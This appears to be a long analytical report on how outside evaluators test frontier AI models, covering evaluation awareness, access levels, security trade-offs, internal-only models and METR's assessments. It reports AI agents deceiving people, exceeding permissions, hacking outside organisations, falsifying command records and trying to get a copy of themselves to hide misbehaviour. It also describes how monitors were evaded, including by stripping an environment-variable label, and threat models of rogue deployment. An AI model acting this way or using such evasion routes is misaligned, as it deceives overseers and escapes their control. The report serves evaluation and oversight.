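observed rate = q · a + (1 − q) · b

If the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, its true rate of misbehaviour is 1/(1 − q) times the observed rate, where q is the share of tests it recognises. The factor is 1.07 for q = 6.5% and 1.19 for q = 16%. Errors of that size would rarely change a conclusion about risk.

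These averages may not apply to the tests that matter most. If a model recognises 90% of an evaluator's deception tests, the factor could be 10. A clean result is also weaker evidence. If only 30 of 300 clean runs seemed real to the model, the upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour rises from about 1% to about 10%. The calculation assumes that the unrecognised runs are otherwise typical and that the detector catches every run in which the model recognised the test.

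Whether white-box access is necessary depends on the question:

| Question | Access that can help answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the model refusing, or unable to do the task? | Helpful-only version and raw reasoning |
| Does suspicion that the model writes down change its behaviour? | Editing the reasoning text |
| Could further training reveal a hidden skill? | Fine-tuning |
| Does the model recognise a test without writing so? | Reading activations |
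| Does that unwritten recognition change its behaviour? | Changing activations |

Charnock and colleagues classify reading activations as grey-box, so by their definitions only the last question clearly needs white-box access. An evaluator without that access could make the tests more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But if it does, some other change in the tests might be the cause, and if it doesn't, the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

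White-box methods can also mislead. A detector might respond to artificial-looking text instead of the model's belief that the text is a test, and changing activations might affect more than the model's awareness of being tested. Evaluators should compare the effect with that of equally large activation changes unrelated to testing. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, AISI's sandbagging research found that activation-based deception detectors became less reliable on larger models and harder tasks.

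Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, so most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests and open models. Apollo is an evaluator, so it would benefit if developers followed its recommendations.

Even so, its request for equal access is hard to dismiss where a developer uses steering to support a safety claim, because an outsider who can't repeat the test has to trust the developer's account of it. The case is much weaker for ordinary capability tests, where better elicitation or a helpful-only version will usually correct a larger error than steering would.

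### The security case against deeper access

Developers worry that deeper access could expose their most valuable secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It accepts that independent testing usually needs more hands-on access than checking a developer's results, and that access to a version of the model with limited safety training may help.

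Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, set out the risks in more detail, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their matrix covers private evaluators of closed models and excludes government regulators. It rates access "high" if it is a main route to the harm, "medium" if it significantly helps, and "low" if it contributes indirectly or to a limited extent.

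| Type of access | Model theft | Copying the method | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use as a weapon | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
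| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and scaffold | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Every type of access carries some risk, and changing a model's internals has the most high-risk ratings. Hurel and colleagues consider queries and evaluation data the least risky overall, although each has a high-risk rating and configuration has none.

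Some of these losses would be permanent, because no contract can recall a stolen model once copies are circulating. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and a full copy, including the weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Limited interfaces can leak secrets too. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who stole part of a commercial language model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Activations and gradients could help someone recover internal parameters or possibly weights.

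A criminal who steals an evaluator's login to a helpful-only model could use the model for a cyberattack without copying it or getting past any refusals. The matrix rates stolen credentials as a medium risk for query access, but it doesn't distinguish helpful-only models from ordinary ones, so it may understate this danger. An evaluator with a few dozen staff may also be less able than a large developer to resist a state-backed attacker, and a single breach could expose several developers' unreleased models.

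These are strong reasons to control access, but the matrix doesn't show that white-box evaluations are too dangerous. It puts reading weights and reading activations in the same row, and the high rating for theft comes mainly from the chance of copying weights. Apollo asks for activations, which evaluators can analyse on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Many of the risks from changing internals involve lasting damage, such as hidden backdoors, but steering a temporary, isolated copy would not alter the model that customers use.

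The ratings also don't measure how likely each harm is, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Many of the real incidents they cite did not involve evaluators. One involved stolen access tokens for a sales chatbot, and another involved a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. These incidents show that such thefts happen, but not how often outside testing leads to them.

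### Safeguards and what they cost

Hurel and colleagues propose multifactor authentication, hardware security keys and checks on evaluators' security before access begins. These ordinary precautions restrict the tests very little, but they take staff time that small evaluators may struggle to spare. Developers would be responsible for all the technical controls and would share responsibility for most of the procedural and contractual ones with evaluators.

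One proposal for sensitive model internals is to use secure enclaves (protected computing environments) and systems that prevent evaluators from exporting data. Apollo Research has suggested secure rooms, or tools that let evaluators analyze internals but not copy them. Charnock and colleagues note that privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient at large computations, and that secure enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Preventing exports also makes it harder for others to check the evaluator's analysis.

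Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some material on site with only part of an audit team, or having an AI system summarise information too sensitive to share directly. A summary reveals less, but the auditors then depend on the system that wrote it.

Hurel and colleagues also recommend recording and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which could expose test questions to the developer. Private tasks might then end up in training data, or staff might adjust the model to pass them. Anthropic says outside evaluations use settings under which it stores no content, and the EU Code of Practice restricts the storage and analysis of test data without the evaluator's permission. A compromise would be to record account activity and query volume by default, and inspect content only under an agreed procedure after a security alert.

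Limiting an evaluator's account to a defined task reduces the damage if someone misuses the account, but it can also stop the evaluator from following up a surprising result. The access agreement should include a quick way to request more access. Without one, an evaluator could find signs of sandbagging and run out of time before getting permission to fine-tune the model.

### A checklist for reading an external result

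1. **Version.** Look for the exact checkpoint and whether it matches the public release. If the report doesn't say, its conclusions may not apply to the released model.
2. **Safeguards.** Check separately whether the classifiers were on and whether the model still had its refusal training. A low score with either in place doesn't show that the underlying ability is low.
3. **Tools.** Find out which scaffold, software and internet access the model had, and whether the evaluator tried alternatives. A single scaffold that it did not adapt to the model probably gives too low a score.
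4. **Budget.** Look for limits on tokens, time, money and queries, the number of attempts, and how many runs reached a limit. If many did, treat the result as a lower bound.
5. **Reasoning.** Check whether the evaluator saw the raw text, a summary or nothing. For claims about deception, also look for whether it could edit the reasoning or examine activations, and how often the model recognised a test.
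6. **Developer's information.** See whether the evaluator received full internal results or only assurances, and whether it could check for test questions in the training data.
7. **Refusals.** Check how the evaluator scored the model's refusals, and which requests for access the developer turned down. If the report lists only what the developer provided, compare that list with AL1 and AL2, and ask the evaluator about anything missing that could change the conclusion.

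## Models the public cannot use

Evaluators without special access cannot test a model until its developer releases it, and some of the most capable models of 2026 were never released to the public. An outsider's options depend partly on why the model is unavailable.

### Why a model is unavailable

A developer's staff sometimes use a model before its planned release, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted the model to higher-security research environments on 7 August because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI began to release the model on 3 September, almost four weeks after restricting it.

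Other models are on limited release. Anthropic has offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners since 7 April 2026, but its terms restrict them to cybersecurity work, so they may not be able to run a general evaluation. Anthropic later released another model in two versions. The system card describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. Outsiders can test Fable 5, but its scores on blocked tasks don't show what the partners can do with Mythos 5.

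A developer may also shelve a model it had planned to release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The bar for internal use may be lower, so a shelved release doesn't show that staff have stopped using the model.

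Finally, a developer may keep a model for its own work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal-only system called Model 2. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The same document mentions Model 1, which Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy widely even among its staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that economic and strategic incentives could quickly increase the number of systems that companies deploy only internally. An earlier example is an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, which METR identified, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

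On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). The manuscripts show some of what the model can do in mathematics, but not how often it failed, how good it is at anything else, or whether the public will ever be able to use it.

### Internal lead times on record

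Developers rarely say when their staff first used a model. Most of the intervals below are therefore minimums based on indirect evidence.

| Model | Earliest date known | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 Feb 2026: widespread staff use begins | 7 Apr 2026 (limited) | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 Aug 2026: OpenAI restricts internal use | From 3 Sep 2026 | At least 27 days |
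| GPT-5 | 10 Jul 2025: METR receives a checkpoint | 7 Aug 2025 | At least 28 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026: training ends | None by 5 Nov 2026 | At least 97 days |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | September 2026 at the latest: training ends | None by 5 Nov 2026 | At least 36 days |

Only the Mythos Preview row uses the developer's own date for the start of internal use, and that model never had a public release. The table therefore contains no complete internal lead time for a public model. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is probably too low, because OpenAI reports training experiments on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August. Counting from 20 July would give 45 days.

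When the developer gives no date, an evaluator's first day of access is a useful substitute, because a usable checkpoint must have existed by then. That day doesn't show when the developer's staff started using the model, so the interval still needs the label "at least".

The lead time for an internal-only model never ends, so it is more useful to measure how long the public waits for a model of equal ability. Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Public models may therefore match a specialised internal model's general score long before they match it at the work the developer uses it for.

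### Five causes of the access gap

Even a public model may be less useful to outsiders than to the developer's staff. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* lists five causes of this gap, starting with the one its author expects to matter most:

1. Non-release: the developer never releases its best model, or gives it only to partners such as the military or hardware suppliers.
2. Deployment lag: staff get the model earlier than outsiders.
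3. Safeguards: the public version refuses work that the internal version will do.
4. Cost and rate limits: outsiders can't afford to run the model as much as staff do, or the developer limits their use.
5. Elicitation techniques: staff can fine-tune the model for their own tasks, while outsiders can't.

In mid-2026, when the strongest models were unavailable to the public at any price, the author estimated a chance of about 10% that Mythos-level models would be the last generation anyone could buy. The release of newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra counts against that scenario. The author also guessed that public models would lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, partly because governments would have more say over releases. Before Mythos, the lag had mattered little because outsiders waited only a few weeks for a slightly better model.

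A constant lag can matter more over time if progress accelerates. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up research at time T, and suppose outsiders have the best model from δ months earlier. The insiders' advantage is

A = U(T) / U(T − δ)

If U doubles every D months, A = 2^(δ/D). For a fixed δ, A stays the same as long as D does and grows if D shrinks. The post illustrates this with a forecast of extremely rapid acceleration, in which a three-month lag gives insiders a 1.4-fold advantage in June 2028 and a 20-fold advantage in May 2029. The author thinks these figures overstate the gap for work other than software research.

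The post is mainly about outsiders who want to use AI for their own research. One commenter notes that people who study models need fine-tuning and access to a model's internals more than those outsiders do, so the fifth cause should probably rank higher for evaluators.

The author also doubted that safeguards were obstructing outside researchers, but several comments suggest that they were. One commenter wrote that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling untrusted AI systems. Another reported that Apollo Research had no access to a version of Fable without the model's strict limits on AI research tasks.

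### Does testing at release come too late?

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model just before release can't deal with several serious risks. A thief could steal the weights while the model was still secret, or employees could misuse it. During training or internal use, the model itself might pursue unintended goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

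METR says crash tests make sense for cars, and choking tests for toys, because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, so METR thinks dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology are better comparisons. Developers in those fields have to take strong security measures long before deployment.

Theft of a model's weights is the hardest of these risks to reverse. A developer can stop internal misuse by ending internal use, and customer misuse by withdrawing the model, but the weights remain worth stealing in both cases. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to secure existing weights before building anything more powerful. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also recommends better monitoring, published policies on how developers will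 handle these risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that releasing a model makes the company more accountable, because users can find problems and press the company to fix them. Nobody outside the company can do this with an internal model, even though the company may be using it to decide how to develop its next public models.

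There is also a good case for keeping release as a checkpoint, because release gives many more people access to a model, including criminals. METR accepts that testing at this stage can prevent harms such as cybercrime through a developer's API, and calls it probably necessary but insufficient. Testing at release also covers a nearly final version with its safeguards in place, whereas a model tested before internal use may change greatly in the following weeks. The checkpoint can work, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

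Early tests can also miss problems. Before its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card, about 12 assessments ran in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A longer check might have found more, but some problems may appear only when many people use a model for real work.

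### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, and it paused reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. Rai mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health database.

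The events at OpenAI led Anthropic to review its own past tests. According to thezvi, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model.

These incidents support METR's claim that a model can act harmfully before its release. An evaluation just before release can't prevent damage during earlier training or tests. But METR's proposal to test earlier would not have been enough either, because the tests themselves gave the models a way out of the test environment. METR's proposals on security and monitoring are more relevant. Anthropic was already monitoring some of its models' activity but still overlooked the three breaches until it reviewed its records.

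The Anthropic cases also show that release status is only part of the problem, because a badly isolated test is dangerous whether or not the model is public. Opus 4.7 came out in April, while Mythos 5 was limited to selected partners. None of these incidents involved weight theft or an employee deliberately misusing a model, so they provide no evidence about those parts of METR's argument.

Restrictions on one model may also shift work to others. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, computing power for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. OpenAI calculates that the increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power for reinforcement learning, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A checkpoint that applies to one model can reduce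 the risk from that model without slowing the developer's overall research.

Evaluators therefore have reason to ask for two tests, one before widespread internal use and one before release, with monitoring in between. The early test should focus on whether the model could escape or sabotage the developer's systems. Tests of safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until those safeguards exist.

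### What outsiders can do

**Extrapolating from public models** is the weakest method, but it needs no cooperation. The estimate is the best public model's time horizon multiplied by 2^(λ/D), the growth factor used for measurement lag, where λ is now the internal lead time. The table gives this factor for Mythos Preview's lead time before its limited release and for the lead time of three to six months guessed in the forum post.

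| Lead time | D = 89 days | D = 131 days | D = 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 90 days | 2.02 | 1.61 | 1.37 |
| 180 days | 4.06 | 2.59 | 1.89 |

When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best public model METR had measured, with a corrected horizon of about 12 hours. The extrapolation in the table gives an internal horizon of 14 to 49 hours. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The extrapolation was consistent with this result, but almost any figure in its range would have been. Including the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 (5 to 66 hours) widens the extrapolated range to 6 to 268 hours.

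The method assumes that the internal model is on trend, so it is least reliable when a model departs from the trend, which is when outsiders most need it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models made that explanation untenable. METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so applying its results to internal ones still requires extrapolation.

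System cards and risk reports can reveal models and problems that outsiders would otherwise never hear about. In its system card for Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic says it found oversights late in its evaluations that could have made it underestimate the model's abilities. It also says its judgements increasingly depend on subjective assessments, because the model did so well on many objectively scored tests.

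The date a report covers may matter more than its publication date. Anthropic's August report described the situation as of 15 July. Its February report, as METR points out, made claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although staff began using Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, that month.

An outsider can still check whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and decided that its evidence did not. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. An outsider could find these weaknesses without access to the model, but would have needed better data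 to make a better estimate.

An evaluator can ask the developer for scores on a benchmark of the evaluator's choice, including for models that the developer hasn't described publicly. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol when cheating made METR's own time-horizon results unreliable. The main weakness is that the developer controls the prompts, the number of attempts and which results it passes on.

An evaluator can check a developer's scores for a restricted model by asking the developer to run the same test on an older public model. If the evaluator can reproduce that result, they are probably using similar methods. If the developer gets 70% and the evaluator gets 55%, the difference needs an explanation before the new model's score is used in a comparison. Results for individual tasks and a sample of transcripts would help find the cause.

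**Send a questionnaire.** A questionnaire can cover matters that no benchmark measures. For its pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used one that OpenAI later updated in part for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A new questionnaire could ask:

- Which is the most capable model in internal use, and when did staff start using it?
- What can its agents do without a person's approval, and on which systems?
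- How much of their activity does the developer monitor, and who reviews the alerts?
- What incidents has it recorded since its last answers?
- Has it trained models in ways that could make their written reasoning less honest?

Asking every developer the same questions makes omissions easier to notice, but a developer can only report what it knows. Until Anthropic reviewed its old tests, it could have said in good faith that none of its models had breached an outside organisation. Evaluators should ask how the developer would have detected an incident, and treat "none found" as weak evidence if nobody has looked.

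Temporary access to an internal model gives much stronger evidence about its abilities, because the evaluator can choose the tasks and check the runs. METR tested Mythos Preview in March during what The Decoder describes as a limited time window. That was enough time to estimate a rough lower bound on the model's time horizon.

Access to a model also doesn't show how well the developer supervises it. While evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR learned of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such cases, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't resolve this question, because that requires deep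 access to the company's internal systems.

### The Frontier Risk Report pilot

METR's pilot, which covered February and March 2026, combined several of these methods. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR did not assess xAI or any Chinese developer. It published the results on 19 May, 49 days after the period ended.

The four companies gave METR grey-box access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used those models. They also provided information about model architecture, monitoring and internal incidents, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR used this information to assess whether an AI agent could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether agents could do this, whether they might try, and whether existing safeguards would stop them.

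METR tested the agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially when progress was easy to check. On MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

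To judge whether agents might attempt harmful actions, METR relied mainly on real incidents, how the companies trained their models, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. To finish hard tasks, or appear to have finished them, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

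The evidence on monitoring was mixed. The strongest models relied on written reasoning for difficult tasks, and METR concluded from their architecture that they couldn't reason at length without it. Reading that text was therefore likely to expose a complicated plan. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Their monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but varied in quality and could be fooled or turned off.

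In a test at Anthropic, a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes from planning the attack would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR inferred that current models would have great difficulty doing the same, because they have to do much of their planning in writing.

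METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's summary gives these conclusions for the four companies together. It leaves out the architecture details and internal-use figures behind those conclusions and, apart from the test at Anthropic, doesn't identify whose monitoring was weak. Readers can use it to learn about the state of the industry, but not to rank the companies or repeat the analysis.

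The July attack on Hugging Face fits the pilot's findings fairly well. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. That is closer to the overreach in pursuit of a task that METR had described in May than to an attempt to gain lasting power. But it is one incident, and it happened during a test rather than in staff's everyday use of the models.

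METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its release. Company-wide assessments can cover models that will never be released, and repeating the same questions can show what has changed since the last assessment. METR's next exercise ran from August to October 2026 and covered only Anthropic. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

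## Evaluators inside the developer, and what they may publish

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with much the same access to live systems, staff and records as its own risk assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers and evaluators could arrange one. An earlier paper led by Jacob Charnock defines the access levels AL1 to AL3, which mainly describe what an evaluator can do with a model. An embedded assessment also examines how the company uses and supervises the model.

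### Working inside the company

An evaluator who tests a model through an API can't see which of the developer's agents can reach the model weights, whether monitoring software covers those agents, or who responds to its alerts. METR could investigate such questions at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, and changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) removed the label. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also missed the activity of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug less than 24 hours after METR found it.

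Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to examine, at a minimum, the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can access, and the models' alignment.

Evaluators need to check monitoring from inside the developer because its summary figures can mislead. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors for written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator therefore has to ask which activity is exempt, as well as how much. The evaluator can then try to fool the monitors and check whether somebody reviews an alert in time to stop the agent.

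To test the limits on agents, evaluators could tell a capable model to break out of its isolated environment. They could also check whether agents can obtain passwords or computing power that their tasks don't require. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that included such tests.

Alignment evaluators with access during training can see behaviour that the final model no longer shows. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. If such remarks later disappear, the model may have stopped suspecting tests or only stopped writing its suspicions down. An evaluator who sees only the final checkpoint won't know that the model ever made these remarks.

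Evaluators get their evidence from systems, staff and documents, and can check each against the others. If a developer's document states that a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions, evaluators can attack the monitor and ask the engineers which attacks the developer left out of its tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant requests for further information by default and explain any refusal.

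### Duration, independence and cost

Evaluators who work on site at a developer may still have limited access. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI, went to OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of that work. Around 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation was missing from the transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts reviewed contained signs that those agents had falsified the record of their own commands. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

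Charnock and colleagues conclude that embedded assessments should be continuous, because monitoring systems and agents' permissions change too quickly for a three-week visit to give lasting assurance. They compare this with nuclear power, where the American regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Another weakness of one-off visits is that a developer that decides when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result.

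Finding enough people would be hard. Anthropic now gives six METR employees this kind of access. Placing teams of the same size at four developers would take 24 people, and METR had about 30 staff in April 2026.

Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also become reluctant to criticise it. The paper's remedies include rotating staff, having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings, and making evaluators wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. At a minimum, evaluators should control the text of their reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or payments that depend on their findings.

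The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could check them for factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether the removals affected its conclusions. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

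Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators inside access. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work, and a court can force them to hand over what they have learned. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its infrastructure. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Having evaluators work in the developer's offices on its laptops reduces this risk, because the most sensitive data never reaches the evaluator's own network.

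### METR's assessment at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, that is about 28 person-weeks, compared with three for the March monitoring exercise.

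Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code written, and records of spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded especially sensitive topics. According to METR, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often and did some of the analysis, so METR relied on Anthropic for expertise as well as data.

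METR mostly studied records and people for the assessment, which included no attack on live systems like the one in March. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, describes the assessment as separate from the company's programme of embedded evaluators. But METR's access went far beyond an API, and any embedded assessment could face the same dispute over publication.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This is a judgement that draws on several kinds of evidence. The main public measurement behind it is the growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

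acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before October 2025

METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, an index that had been rising by 10 points a year would now be rising by 19. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

The earlier estimate of 1.7, which left out the newest unreleased models, came from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The latest of those models, Model 4, finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the interval, so the higher number alone is weak evidence of a faster trend. The added models are better evidence that the gains continued after Claude Mythos Preview.

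A faster trend makes the internal lead time more important. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, the 42 days between first staff use of Mythos Preview and its limited release would contain as much progress as 80 days did before.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. One way to read that guess is to take the earlier rate of improvement as 1 and the current rate as 2. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the earlier rate. If the current rate were 1.3 or 3, the rate without AI would be 1.06 or 1.4, respectively. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

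Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. The two figures can still both be right. If AI speeds up a share f of the necessary work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

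1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 12, the result is 2 when f is about 55%. Most of the remaining time then goes to work that AI doesn't help with.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed data arrived.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. It published a version on 5 November, a week after the work ended, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that version. METR writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence behind them, including the detailed description of the data and, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks.

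Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish defended the redactions more fully in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which match his.

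Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public received the verdict without the evidence. METR partly agrees. According to Infobae, it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep a description of new training methods out of a public document, but a much weaker reason for METR to be the only outside organisation that sees the evidence. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full report under the same confidentiality terms, or give it to a government body. Neither step would reveal the methods to rivals, and a second reader could say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

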